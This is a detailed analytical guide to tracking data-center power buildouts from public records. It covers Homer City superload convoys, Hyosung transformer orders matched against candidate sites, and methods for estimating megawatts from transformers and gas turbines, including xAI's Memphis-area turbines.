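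Highway notices are faster and free. In April 2025, PennDOT's *Slow-Moving Superload Set to Move Through Westmoreland County Today* listed the cargo (a steel cone), its dimensions, its weight (153 tons), its origin and destination, and the roads in order. Columbia Scanner, a local news site, published an even more exact notice for a five-night move to a power plant near Berwick, Pennsylvania. It divides the route into nightly stages and gives the first as 5.1 miles. Other notices name the trucking company, as PennDOT did when it changed the date of another superload to September 17. That helps because haulers often post their own schedules and photographs.

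Edwards announced its Homer City runs on Facebook, and local stations repeated the announcements. Several outlets that report the same departure time may therefore share a single source.

### A log of the Homer City deliveries

Homer City is about an hour east of Pittsburgh. Its power plant was once the largest coal plant in Pennsylvania, and the developers are replacing it with a gas-fired plant and a data-center campus on 3,200 acres. Each entry below gives what became public on that date and what an outside observer could have learned from it.

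- April 2, 2025. GE Vernova's *Homer City Redevelopment and Kiewit announce country's largest natural gas-powered data center* (2025) promised up to 4.5 GW from seven gas turbines, with the first deliveries in 2026. Indiana County CEO's *Homer City Redevelopment and Kiewit Announce Country's Largest Natural Gas-Powered Data Center*, from a local development group, added the model, the 7HA.02. An observer could have known the maker, the model, the number and the planned capacity 17 months before the first convoy.

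- Summer 2025. Napsha, a reporter for the news site TribLive, wrote that a legal dispute over the old plant's demolition had ended on July 1. The developer still expected to produce power in 2027, and it had not revealed how many data centers the plant might supply or who would own them. In its air-permit review, Pennsylvania DEP, the state's environmental regulator, described a combined-cycle plant. In this design, the hot exhaust of each gas turbine passes through a heat recovery steam generator, a very large boiler, and the steam drives a further turbine. An observer could now expect boiler parts on the road as well as gas turbines.

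- January or February 2026. Edwards began the bridge work with PennDOT, counting back from Sanford's remark in September. Someone who already suspected that Homer City's equipment would come by road could have asked for the correspondence and learned of the move about half a year early.

- March 31 and April 2026. Axios (2026) reported that the first vertical steel beams would go up that week. Homer City Redevelopment then announced that the steel was for a switchgear building, which will connect the campus to the regional grid. The company listed tanks, housings for the steam generators and turbine assembly among the next steps. In a progress list from the same period, Indiana County CEO counted nearly 1,300 workers on the site, 14 of 18 major state environmental permits and six of eight building permits. The first turbine was still due in 2026. An observer could have concluded that the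 heavy deliveries were months away, not years.

- September 2, 2026. WDAD published the hauling plan. The first phase would run from September 14 to October 16 with 20 pieces, the second from November 5 until just before Thanksgiving, and the third from January 4, 2027. The station gave the start of power production as "2027 or 2028", an early public sign of delay. WPXI's *Construction deliveries for Homer City power plant & data center* put the total at more than 50 trucks. An observer now had a delivery calendar for the next four months.

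- September 7. Sanford gave WPXI a cargo range of "238,000 up to 440,000", without a unit. The vehicles would be about 206 feet long and travel at 3 to 15 miles per hour, six days a week except for two Saturdays with local festivals or parades. That left fewer than 30 working days for the first phase. Each large load needed two days for the trip, so an observer could have worked out that 20 pieces would take more than one trailer.

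- September 13. WDAD reported that Edwards had put off the first departure from Monday to Tuesday to refine the route, and that 53 loads would travel by January. The same report named the French factory and the port of Mobile. With a maker, a place of origin and an American port, a researcher could go back to the bills of lading and look for the same machines there.

- September 15 to 17. WPXI moved the start to Wednesday, September 16, and published a timetable that included an evening closure of the bridge over the Conemaugh River. The first load left that day. WPXI's *Onlookers gather in Delmont to watch first massive superload truck pass through* (2026) showed it live on Route 66 after 5:30 p.m. By midnight it had stopped near Blairsville, according to WDAD's *No Problems Reported with Superload After First Day of Travel* (2026), and it was due at the site the next day. The station also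 reported that Edwards was moving 15 heat recovery steam generators in this phase, although its September 13 report had mentioned only turbine components. An observer could now expect both kinds of equipment in the convoys.

- September 18. WDAD's *PennDOT Announces Details on Second "Superload" for Homer City Generation* (2026) gave the route and times for September 21 and 22, including a stop at a staging area to add equipment to the vehicle. With three days' notice, anyone could choose a spot beside the road and photograph the load.

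- October 21. WDAD's *Two Superloads on the Road Today for Homer City Energy Campus* (2026) showed that convoys were still running five days after the planned end of the first phase. An observer could have known that the schedule had slipped or that Edwards had added loads.

- October 22. Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026) reported that the first of the seven turbines was on its foundation and that more than 2,000 people were working on the project. Amazon's plan for 36 data centers next door had only just entered the county's review, and opponents were still contesting the power plant's air permit.

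- November 17 to 19. The company announced that two of the seven turbines were on their foundations and that it was aiming for first power in early 2028, as reported in Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Seeks Federal Loan Guarantee; 2 of 7 Gas Turbines Set* (2026). WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026) confirmed the model and put the cost of the gas plant at $10 billion. An observer could now count two installed turbines without relying on the convoys at all.

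### What the convoys added

The convoys showed that the ordered turbines were arriving, and when. GE Vernova had promised the first deliveries for 2026, and two turbines were in place about two months after the first convoy left the river. The convoys revealed little about the plant's size, since the order announcement and the air permit had already given the number and model of the turbines.

First power still slipped from 2027 to early 2028. An observer could not have predicted the new date from the road schedule, because a turbine on its foundation also needs fuel, a grid connection and its share of the steam equipment. Convoy notices would not have shown that the federal government had, according to Marcellus Drilling News, recently widened its environmental review for a loan guarantee to include a new six-mile gas pipeline.

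WPXI called the loads "data center deliveries", but all the cargo that the stations identified was for the power plant, not for computing. In late October, Amazon still didn't have the county's approval for its 36 data centers. Axios reported that the plant will also supply the regional grid, so some of its electricity may never go to the data centers. An observer who assumed that 4.5 GW of turbines meant 4.5 GW of computing would have counted data centers that Amazon might not be allowed to build.

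The number of convoys is a poor guide to the number of machines. Edwards planned 53 loads for a plant with seven gas turbines, or between seven and eight loads per turbine. The 15 heat recovery steam generators reported were probably sections, since a plant like this normally has one generator per gas turbine and makers ship large ones in pieces. Counting them as complete units would roughly double the estimated size of the plant.

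### Mistakes in the public record

Local coverage of Homer City was unusually good, but it contained mistakes that could mislead an investigator, the most serious of which was about weight. Sanford's figures must be in pounds, the usual unit for American haulers, and they come to between 119 and 220 tons of cargo. On the day of the first move, however, WPXI reported "more than 380 tons of equipment". That figure probably included the trailer and trucks, which would have accounted for at least 160 tons.

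A bill of lading gives the weight of the cargo without the road trailer. If a reported weight of 380 tons includes the trailer, a researcher who searched customs records for a 380-ton machine would find nothing or the wrong machine. The axle diagram in the road permit should show whether the figure includes the trailer, because the diagram has to account for the whole vehicle.

WDAD usually called the dock the Schenley Docks, in Armstrong County, and WPXI called it the Armstrong Terminal, in Freeport. These appear to be the same place. But WDAD's September 2 report had the route starting in Sewickley, and its September 13 report placed Schenley in Allegheny County. Sewickley is on the Ohio River below Pittsburgh, while Schenley is on the Allegheny River above it, so anyone looking for the barges at Sewickley would have been on the wrong river. The names sound alike, and a reporter may have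 misheard an interview. The September 13 report also said the convoy would reach Leechburg after a little over six miles, which fits Schenley and rules out Sewickley.

The date of the first departure also changed, from September 14 to 15 and then to 16, and WPXI had reported on September 7 that deliveries would come "this week". An advance notice is evidence of a plan, so a better source for the date of the move itself is someone who saw the load, such as the residents who waited beside Route 66 in Delmont for more than an hour.

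Counting convoys from the daily notices would have led to another mistake, overstating the number of deliveries. Three WDAD reports, from October 21, 26 and 28, announced two movements each. One of the six was an empty trailer returning to the dock. WDAD's *Two Runs for Homer City Generation Will Be Made Today* (2026) explained that it was wider than normal and still needed plenty of room, so a driver behind it could easily have mistaken it for a delivery. The other five movements carried loads to the site, but two had set out the day before and stopped overnight, including the one in WDAD's *Edwards Moving and Rigging Announces Two Deliveries to HC Energy Campus Today* (2026). An observer who logged every convoy each day would have counted eight movements for five loads.

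A simple way to avoid this is to give each load its own line in the log, with the dates it left the dock and reached the site. Anything traveling toward the dock goes on a separate list. Photographs help identify a load seen on two consecutive days, because its shape, covers and markings will be the same.

### Loads that look alike

The roads to Homer City carry other superloads. On April 17, 2025, two weeks after the turbine announcement, the 153-ton steel cone traveled east on Route 22 and turned north on Route 119 into Indiana County, which includes Homer City. Its weight was within the range Sanford later gave for the turbine and boiler loads. A witness could easily have mistaken it for an early delivery to Homer City, but PennDOT's notice listed its destination as Columbiana, Ohio.

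Without such a notice, an older report can sometimes help. Butler Eagle's *Superload moving through Butler County Thursday* described a load 136 feet long and weighing 150 tons, with "no official word" on what it was. It was going from Allegheny County to Columbiana by the same two highways. Its length, approximate weight, origin and destination match those of the April 2025 cone, so it was probably a similar piece of steel.

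Size alone doesn't identify a load either. Connect Radio reported a 213-foot, 294-ton superload traveling more than 400 miles from West Milton, New York, to Wampum, Pennsylvania. It was slightly longer than the Homer City vehicles but unrelated to them.

Wind farms are the most common source of confusion, partly because of the word "turbine". PennDOT's *CPV Rogue's Wind Superloads Update* warned drivers in four Pennsylvania counties about blades, tower sections and "turbine parts". A search of highway notices for "turbine" would find these loads alongside gas turbines. The loads can also look alike to a passing driver, because tower sections and some power-plant equipment are both large steel cylinders that travel with a police escort.

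The trailer can help distinguish a wind turbine blade from a gas turbine. A blade is long but fairly light, so it needs a long trailer with few axles. A gas turbine is short and dense, and its trailer is long because the weight has to be spread over many axles. Delivery schedules also differ. PennDOT's *Windmill Blade Deliveries Continue Through Bedford and Somerset Counties This Week* (2026) lists six departures in three days, some only an hour apart, while the largest Homer City loads each took two days.

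Wind-farm notices are often more informative than those for data centers. The notice for the CPV project names the wind farm and assigns the loads to three routes by type of cargo. PennDOT's *Final Windmill Superload Movement Postponed Until Tomorrow* gives the part that will move, the new date and every road. These details make it easy to rule out wind loads when tracing data-center deliveries. If a large load crosses Pennsylvania on a day and road that a wind-farm notice covers, it is probably the load described in the notice.

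### A transformer without a route

The transformer that crossed Harford County, Maryland, is much harder to trace. The state announced the move on a Saturday afternoon, two days ahead, and gave the weight, 560,500 pounds, but neither a route nor an arrival time. Clark (2026), in *Maryland traffic faces oversized double whammy*, gives the date as Monday night, August 31, and the area as Baltimore and Harford counties. The same story says the state did publish a route for another load that weekend, part of a large metal sculpture that would travel to Washington on I-495 and Connecticut Avenue between 3 and 7 a.m. Officials gave no reason for omitting the transformer's route, and the omission does not show that the move was secret or that the transformer was going to a data center.

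The picture with Clark's other story, in the Harford County paper, shows an enormous transformer on a wet highway at night, with police and escort vehicles. It is labeled "News Graphic", and its description specifies a "realistic, cinematic" style and "slight motion blur", which reads like instructions to an image generator. An analyst therefore can't rely on the picture to count axles or compare the transformer with a maker's catalog.

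The 280-ton figure may also be less certain than it looks. Clark gives it as the weight of the transformer, but the Homer City coverage shows how easily the weight of the whole vehicle can be reported as the weight of its cargo. If that happened here, the transformer could weigh far less.

The researcher would next request the permit from Maryland's highway agency, which should give the axle weights, route and destination. The researcher could also search ship records for a single heavy transformer that landed at Baltimore in the weeks before the move, allowing for a range of weights. Neither step is sure to lead to a data center, because the buyer may be a utility, and an American-made transformer would have no import record.

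## Matching supplier orders to sites

Suppliers' announcements are often the first public sign of a project. A manufacturer may announce an order for a large transformer two or three years before delivery, while a highway notice may appear only two days before. Many announcements omit the buyer and the site, so an observer has to infer both from voltages, dates and regions.

### From reservation to installation

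A reservation holds a place in a factory's production schedule. The buyer usually pays a deposit but may not yet have a final design or a site. A firm order is a contract for particular equipment, with a price and delivery dates. A shipment is equipment that has left the factory. Installation is complete when crews have set the machine on its foundation, connected it and tested it, and until then it supplies no power.

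| Disclosure | Stage it normally reports | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Press release about a sale | Firm order, sometimes only a reservation | Buyer, site, number of units |
| Stock-exchange notice | Firm order | Buyer, site |
| Quarterly order book | Undelivered firm orders in total, sometimes with reservations added | Individual projects |
| Revenue by customer | Equipment already built or delivered | Type of equipment, site |
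| Customer reference list | Delivery or installation | Customer, exact place |
| Contract with a public body | Firm order | Later changes |
| Turbine lessor's report | Capacity on lease | Where the machines are |
| Builder's or developer's update | Delivery or installation | Maker, rating |

Reservations are the hardest stage to see from outside. HICO America is the US sales company of Hyosung Heavy Industries, a South Korean manufacturer. In its 2024 presentation *The Experience and Technical Capability for a 765kV Future*, it offered reserved production slots to buyers of equipment for 765 kV lines, the highest voltage on the American grid, but did not disclose how many slots it had or who had taken them. The presentation also lists 63 transformers for American 765 kV lines by rating, quantity and year of entering service, without the customers' names.

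Suppliers' order totals are too coarse to identify a single site. Money Today's *Hyosung Heavy Industries, AI Data Center Developer Upgo, Accumulates North American Order* (2026) puts Hyosung's undelivered orders at 17.5 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, with 57 percent from North America. The North American orders total about 10 trillion won, and an order for two data centers might be 4 percent of that.

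Revenue by customer is more useful because it can reveal names that order announcements omit. According to Money Today, HICO America's recent revenue came partly from Intersect Power (13 percent), SoftBank (9 percent), LS Power (5 percent) and xAI (3 percent). Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought the energy developer Intersect Power earlier in 2026. These shares show that the companies were already customers, but not what they bought or where they put it.

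A new lease in a lessor's report doesn't mean that a factory has made a new turbine, because the turbines that a company such as xAI leases may have run elsewhere before. Developers such as Fermi America also announce their own purchases, and these announcements at least identify the site.

One machine can appear in several of these disclosures over the years, first as a reservation, then as an order, and later as revenue, so adding them together will count it more than once.

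### How to match an anonymous order

Some orders need no matching. NewsTomato's *효성중, 브라질 수력발전 프로젝트에 초고압변압기 공급* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hyosung announced the sale of six 500 kV transformers to Andritz Hydro for the Foz do Areia hydroelectric plant in Brazil. The buyer, plant, voltage and quantity are all public, so an observer only has to wait for the shipment. Hyosung discloses much less about its orders for American data centers, probably because the customers want it that way.

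For an anonymous order, the researcher should start with the stock-exchange notice in its original language, because translations often drop contract dates. The next job is to list every known project that could use the equipment and test each one against four details:

1. Voltage. The site needs a line at the transformer's higher voltage, either in place or due by the time the transformer arrives.
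2. Number of units. A large campus needs several transformers and usually a spare, so an order for two is a poor match for a ten-gigawatt project.
3. Delivery dates. Transformers should arrive before the grid connection is due to open, with some months left for installation and testing.
4. Region. Descriptions such as "southern United States" are vague, but they can exclude a project.

Rare details are the most useful for matching an order to a site. A 765 kV transformer can connect to few places, while thousands of sites could use lower-voltage equipment. *LS Electric wins $94m US AI data center equipment deal* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the South Korean company announced a $93.83 million order for power distribution systems for an American AI data center. Voltage does little to identify that site, because almost every large data center has this kind of equipment.

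A project that passes all four tests is still only a candidate until a second source, such as a utility's filing, a bill of lading or a road permit, confirms the match. The second source must not have drawn its information from the same announcement as the first.

### Hyosung's order of September 2026

On September 14, 2026, Hyosung signed two transformer contracts worth a total of 386.6 billion won. *Hyosung secures $287 million US orders for UHV transformers* (Evertiq, 2026) and *Hyosung Heavy Industries secures $277 mil. in US Big Tech orders* (Lee, 2026) both describe these contracts, and their totals differ by $10 million because they used different exchange rates. A researcher who logged orders in dollars could easily count them twice. Both reports identify the buyers only as two big American technology companies, and the destinations only as new AI data centers in the northern and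 southern United States.

The contract terms in the exchange notices are more helpful. *조현준의 美 전력 승부 통했다...효성重, 빅테크 2곳서 3865억 수주* (전, 2026) reports that the 345 kV contract is worth 166.5 billion won and runs to August 2028, while the 765 kV contract is worth 220 billion won and runs to February 2029. The 765 kV contract also includes reactors, which hold down the voltage on long, lightly loaded lines. In both cases, HICO America won the project from the customer and then ordered the equipment from Hyosung.

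None of these reports connects a voltage to a region. If each company placed one order for one site, the 765 kV transformers could be going north and the 345 kV ones south, or the reverse, and there are plausible candidates for both possibilities.

If the 765 kV equipment is going north, the natural place to look is the territory of American Electric Power (AEP), a utility that owns and operates 90 percent of the existing 765 kV network, according to The Information. AEP's largest new customer there is SB Energy, which plans a ten-gigawatt data-center campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant at Piketon, Ohio. When it announced the project, AEP (2026) expected power to begin flowing in 2029, which fits a contract that ends in February of that year. A Department of Energy fact sheet lists new 765 kV lines and four substations, which would need many transformers.

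The problem with this match is the buyer. SB Energy belongs to SoftBank, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, and SoftBank is a Japanese company. Although SoftBank already buys from HICO America, AEP may be buying the substation equipment itself and charging SB Energy for it. In that case, Hyosung would probably have described its customer as a utility. The project was also at an early stage. In October 2026, a month after Hyosung signed, the regional grid operator PJM was still planning its study of the campus, according to Utility Dive's *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (2026).

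The 345 kV transformers would then be going south, where there are too many possible sites to identify the right ones. The main lines of the Texas grid run at that voltage, and Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that in June the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking more than 438 GW of proposed large loads, nearly 89 percent of it for data centers. xAI is a known customer, but its data centers around Memphis are less likely destinations because the main lines there run at 500 and 161 kV.

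Suppose the 765 kV equipment is going to Texas. The state is building its first lines at that voltage, and the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2026), a think tank, expects the extra capacity from three of them to serve mainly data centers in West Texas. According to Utility Dive, the utility Oncor applied in December 2025 to build one 180-mile line and planned to energize it by December 2028, close to Hyosung's delivery date. The lines in ERCOT's *AEP Texas, CPS Energy, Oncor and CNP Texas 765-kV-STEP Eastern Backbone Project* (2025) fit less well because they will enter service between 2030 and 2032, so a buyer would have to store the transformers for a year or more. Intersect Power has solar plants and batteries in Texas, so Alphabet could plausibly be the buyer, though this is a guess.

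Pine Island, Minnesota, is a possible northern destination for the 345 kV transformers. *Pine Island 345kV for Skyway Data Ctr*, a post on the campaigner's blog Legalectric, describes a 345 kV line for a data center there. A new 765 kV line will pass nearby without connecting directly to the data center, so a careless match could wrongly assign that line's equipment to the site.

Neither the notices nor the press reports give the number of units, which might have separated these candidates, but prices from other contracts allow a rough estimate. HD Hyundai Electric, a South Korean competitor, sold 24 transformers and reactors for 765 kV lines to a Texas power company for 277.8 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supply Contract for Extra High Voltage Transformers and Reactors*. At that price, about 11.6 billion won each, Hyosung's 765 kV contract would cover 19 units. Transformer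 Technology's *Hyosung Heavy Industries Secures $150M U.S. Grid Equipment Contract* (2025) gives a little over 200 billion won for 29 transformers and reactors plus 24 circuit breakers. Because that total includes the breakers, each transformer or reactor averaged at most about 7 billion won, and at that price the 765 kV contract would cover more than 30.

Even an exact unit count would need interpreting, because all the American 765 kV transformers on HICO America's list are single-phase, and a working set needs three. Reactors also add to the count but supply no power. An estimate of 19 to 30-odd units suggests a large project, which fits both Piketon and West Texas.

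As of early December 2026, public evidence points to two American data-center sites, at least one with access to a 765 kV line by about 2029, but doesn't identify either. Utility filings are the best place to look next, because a substation application may specify the equipment and its owner. If Hyosung makes the transformers in South Korea, they should start to appear in bills of lading by 2028, probably with HICO America as the consignee, and road permits will give their destinations. But Hyosung can also make 765 kV transformers at its Memphis factory, and those would leave no import record.

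### How long buyers wait

Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid. Money Today gave a similar figure for the industry in September 2026, two to three years.

Exchange notices give newer figures for particular contracts. Hyosung's 345 kV contract ends about 102 weeks after signing, and its 765 kV contract ends about 128 weeks after. According to Asia Business Daily, HD Hyundai Electric announced a contract in May 2026 to supply 765 kV equipment to a utility in the central United States, and the contract runs about 173 weeks, to August 31, 2029. Transformer Technology's *Hyosung to Supply Ultra-High-Voltage Transformers for $540M U.S. Project* (2026) describes a five-year contract that ends in January 2031. These end dates overstate how long a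 customer must wait for a first transformer, because they are for the last delivery and some buyers ask for later delivery to match when their site will be ready.

At Homer City, for example, about a year and a half passed between the public announcement of the order for large gas turbines and the report of the first turbine on its foundation. The developer may have reserved its place in the production queue well before the announcement, so its full wait could have been longer. A buyer without a reservation can't expect to match that year and a half.

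Long waits encourage companies to order equipment before they have a site or a tenant. The oil company Chevron reportedly ordered gas turbines about two years before its agreement to supply Microsoft with power. Before the agreement, an observer could have counted the turbines but had no sound basis for assigning them to Microsoft. Once it was public, an observer could have counted the same turbines twice by listing the power plant as a new project.

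An early order is weaker evidence of where equipment will go than a later one. A company with several campuses can send a transformer to whichever one is ready first, provided the voltages match. Redirecting is easy with common 345 kV equipment but much harder at 765 kV. A buyer can also cancel the order or resell its place in the factory's production queue, and may not have to announce either. It makes sense to record the site as provisional until there is evidence of a foundation or a shipment.

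### The 2021 list of Chinese-made transformers

Public documents can be more useful for matching orders to sites when the buyers are utilities. In 2021 Michael Mabee, a grid-security campaigner, filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission about Chinese equipment in the American grid. His exhibit to the complaint, *Partial List of Chinese-Manufactured Transformers & Equipment in the U.S. Energy Sector*, has 158 numbered entries, many with a place, a voltage and a rating in MVA.

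Over half of the entries come from two contracts under which Doubletree Systems sold equipment to the city of Anaheim and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency. Doubletree is a California company that imported transformers from the Chinese maker Jiangsu Huapeng. The contract papers also described transformers for other customers, apparently as references, which revealed sales to private companies that had published nothing themselves. A data-center supplier that bids for work with a city-owned utility could reveal its other sales in the same way.

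Mabee added deliveries listed on the manufacturer's website and several dozen bills of lading to the list. Combining these sources sometimes gives a full match. For example, the federal contract was for a 345 kV, 600 MVA transformer at the Ault substation in Colorado. A bill of lading shows Jiangsu Huapeng shipping a transformer of the same type to the same agency, weighing 287.5 tonnes with its packing and parts, under a tariff code for units above 500 MVA. The list has these as separate entries, but they probably describe one machine, with its site given in the contract and its shipment recorded in the bill of lading.

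Mabee warns that the list contains duplicates, and there are many. A 345 kV, 610 MVA transformer for the Bayonne Energy Center in New Jersey appears four times. There may be two transformers, since the manufacturer's website listed deliveries to Bayonne in 2011 and 2017. Two entries for the utility MidAmerican probably describe the same shipment, since both give a weight of 520,840 kg, though only one names the substation, Diamond Trail in Iowa.

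There are errors in the ratings too. One entry lists two transformers at a New Jersey power station at 2,976 MVA, while another gives 350 MVA for the station's units. The larger figure is probably missing a decimal point. Adding up the list uncorrected would greatly overstate capacity, so researchers need to check each entry against the others for the same location.

The method works less well for data centers because technology companies don't have to publish their purchases. But if a city or federal agency builds the substation, its contract may be public, and the losing bids are worth requesting as well as the winning one.

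### Announcements and share prices

Suppliers have an incentive to make their orders sound important. Hyosung had raised its 2026 order target from 8.4 to 12 trillion won, and the September contracts brought its total to nearly 9.7 trillion. It had set up a data-center team earlier that month, and its chairman was calling the boom a once-in-60-years "supercycle". Three weeks before the order, the broker SK Securities had recommended the shares partly because HICO America was gaining data-center customers, as 이데일리's *효성중공업, AI 데이터센터 고객 확대…목표가 400만원 유지-SK* (2026) reports.

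Order totals are particularly easy to inflate without stating anything false. *AI 전력 수요 타고 북미 공략···미국 수주 53억달러 전망* (강, 2026) puts Hyosung's American orders at $2.38 billion in 2025 and $5.29 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is annualized, so it includes orders that customers had not yet placed.

The contract terms are more trustworthy. South Korean rules require a large listed company to disclose any single supply contract worth at least 2.5 percent of its annual sales, and Hyosung's two contracts came to 2.79 and 3.69 percent. The exchange could penalize a company for reporting a false amount, signing date or delivery period, and the company must normally publish a correction if the contract changes. False technical claims are also risky when the audience can check them. HICO America presented its list of 63 transformers at a workshop on the Texas grid, and buyers in that industry could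 check the list against their own purchases.

On the buyer's side, a financial commitment is the best evidence that a project is real. SB Energy has committed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission at Piketon, and Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, reports that the campus accounts for 10.4 GW of the 84 GW of large loads under contract with AEP. Such a contract is much stronger evidence than inclusion in the 438 GW of proposals in Texas, although AEP also has an incentive to impress its shareholders.

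A supplier risks little by using labels such as "AI data center" and "Big Tech" loosely. This weakens the main argument against matching the Hyosung order to Piketon, which is that SoftBank isn't an American technology company. The voltage and delivery date are harder to misstate, and both fit Piketon, so it should stay on the list of candidates until a filing or a shipment rules it out.

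## Estimating power from transformers and gas turbines

An observer who knows what equipment has reached a site must still estimate the equipment's capacity in megawatts. The calculation is simple for transformers, and most mistakes come from counting spares or equipment that serves someone else. Gas turbines are harder because output varies so much between models. Estimates of capacity at xAI's sites in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, differ by hundreds of megawatts, even though the sites' public record is unusually full.

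### Transformers

The basic formula is:

Facility power in MW = (transformers − spares) × MVA per transformer × power factor

Suppose a campus substation has four transformers of 100 MVA each and the power factor is 0.95. Utilities usually design a substation to carry its full load with one transformer out of service, so the estimate counts only three. They supply 285 MW of facility power, or about 220 MW of IT power at the usual facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3. Counting all four at their full rating and treating the total as IT power would give 400 MW, nearly twice as much.

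A transformer's MVA figure can be ambiguous because heat limits the load it can carry, so the rating depends on cooling. Many nameplates give three ratings, such as 60/80/100 MVA. The lowest applies when oil and air circulate naturally, the middle one when some of the fans are running, and the highest when all the fans, and sometimes oil pumps, are running. The highest is the right one for estimating what a site can draw, since the operator can leave the fans on. But a permit or order notice may give a single number without the cooling stage. If that number is the lowest rating, the transformer can carry about two-thirds more.

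If the transformers are single-phase, a delivery of seven probably means two sets of three and a spare. The observer also has to check whether the MVA figure is for one unit or for the set of three.

Another mistake is to add up the ratings of transformers that carry the same power one after another. Electricity may pass through a large transformer at the substation and then a smaller one beside the data hall, and adding the two ratings counts the same power twice. At a site with its own turbines, step-up transformers raise the voltage of the generators' output, so adding their ratings to the turbines' capacity also double-counts.

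A substation next to a data center may also serve a town or a factory, or connect two transmission lines. The equipment count then gives only an upper limit on the site's power. A utility's single-line diagram, which traces each circuit from the incoming line to the customer, shows which transformers feed the site. A service agreement is better still because it states how much power the utility has promised the site, which may be less than the transformers could carry.

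Both problems arise at xAI's sites. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile from a firm that tracks energy projects, cites a May 2025 document from the Memphis utility. Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in the city, was then receiving 150 MW from the grid, and the company had requested another 150 MW. Cleanview later saw what it believes is a completed second substation in satellite images, so it counts 300 MW for the site. The images are good evidence that the equipment is there, but not that the utility is delivering the second 150 MW.

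According to Cleanview, Colossus 2, the larger data center that xAI's Southaven site powers, had no utility power in May 2026. The site is a former power plant that xAI bought, and its high-voltage lines run to another gas plant nearby. An observer could easily mistake these lines for a grid supply.

### Turbine models and their ratings

Estimating a turbine's power starts with identifying its model. The table gives ratings for the models relevant to the xAI case. Several ratings come from a Texas permit filing for a power plant near the Port of Brownsville by SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) describes the filing. Other ratings come from Cleanview and from the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), which compiles state emails and manufacturers' data sheets on Southaven.

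| Model | Output per unit | Site or project |
|---|---|---|
| Solar SMT-130 | 16.5 MW | Memphis, Southaven, Brownsville |
| GE Vernova TM2500 | 25 to 27 MW in filings, up to 37 MW on the maker's sheet | Southaven, Brownsville |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 27 MW | Brownsville |
| Life Cycle Power M35 | 35 MW | Southaven |
| Solar Titan 350 | 35 MW or slightly more | Southaven, permanent plant |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 50 MW | Southaven, permanent plant |
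| GE Vernova 7E | 89 MW | Brownsville, second phase |
| Doosan DGT6-300H | 380 MW | On order for xAI |

Even the right model name can leave a wide range of possible power outputs. GE Vernova's 2025 sheet for the TM2500 lists 36.9 MW at 60 hertz, the American grid frequency, and 34.6 MW at 50 hertz, which most other countries use. An older brochure lists 34.9 and 30.7 MW. It also describes sales to Egypt, where 20 units provided 500 MW, or 25 MW each, and to Algeria, where 24 units provided a little over 480 MW, or about 20 MW each. Both figures are well below the standard rating. Hot weather probably explains part of the gap, and some of the machines may have been older versions.

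The M35 uses the same GE engine as the current TM2500, the LM2500+G4. But in September 2025, xAI's consultant gave Mississippi regulators figures of 35 MW for the M35 and 25 MW for each TM2500. Some of xAI's TM2500s are older versions, which may explain the difference.

One M35 travels on four trailers, which carry the turbine, the generator, the air inlet and the exhaust, so a witness who counted each trailer as a turbine would report four times the real number. The generator trailer weighs 224,000 pounds, which makes it a superload in Pennsylvania. The turbine trailer weighs less than half as much.

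### Heat, altitude and spare units

The standard conditions behind a nameplate rating are 15°C (59°F), 60 percent humidity and sea level. Hot or thin air is less dense, so less of it passes through the turbine and the output falls. As a rule of thumb, a turbine loses 0.5 to 1 percent of its output for each degree Celsius above 15, and about 3 percent for each 1,000 feet of altitude. This gives a second formula:

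Usable MW = (turbines − spares) × standard rating × heat factor × altitude factor

Ten TM2500s rated at 36.9 MW each have a combined nameplate capacity of 369 MW. On a 33°C afternoon in Memphis, about 300 feet above sea level, the heat factor is 0.87, at 0.7 percent per degree, and the altitude factor is 0.99. If the operator keeps one unit in reserve, the other nine supply about 286 MW. In Denver, at 5,000 feet, those nine would supply less than 250 MW. A permit or contract may already give the output for local conditions, in which case reducing it again would make the estimate too low.

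The number of spare turbines a site needs depends on their size and on whether the site has another source of power. A site without a grid connection needs enough turbines to keep running while some are down for repair. A site with five large turbines loses a fifth of its capacity when one is down, far more than a site with 69 small ones. Batteries don't add to a site's total generating capacity, because they only store power that the turbines or the grid have produced.

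The last adjustment is for steam, which adds to the output of a combined-cycle plant but not a simple-cycle one, where the gas turbine runs alone. GE Vernova's sheet lists a single TM2500 at 36.9 MW in simple cycle and 51.5 MW in combined cycle, a gain of 40 percent. Homer City's seven turbines reach their planned 4.5 GW only with steam. The steam adjustment doesn't apply to the temporary turbines at Southaven, because the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* with xAI's affiliate describes them as simple cycle.

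### How observers found xAI's turbines

xAI brought in turbines because the grid could not supply Colossus 1 quickly enough. In a letter to Musk, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) put the number there at 16 or more by June 12, 2024, with a capacity of 105 MW. The company later applied for a permit for 15 turbines. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, published aerial photographs that showed 35, with a capacity of 422 MW, as reported in Bisnow's *Elon Musk's xAI Acquires Power Plant Site Near AI Data Centers*. The application was therefore a poor guide to what stood on the ground.

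Local reporters spotted the next group of turbines before xAI installed it. 512 Pixels' *xAI Gathering Turbines for Second Memphis Site, One Mile Outside of City* quotes Samuel Hardiman's reporting in the Daily Memphian. In early June 2025, a reporter saw six or seven turbines in a Southaven field used as a laydown yard. Two weeks later, the field held dozens of turbines and other energy equipment, none of it running. The newspaper had also seen workers travel between xAI's new data center and a former power plant half a mile south of the field, and asked whether the turbines would go there. The first ones reached the plant around August 1, about six weeks after the second visit to the yard.

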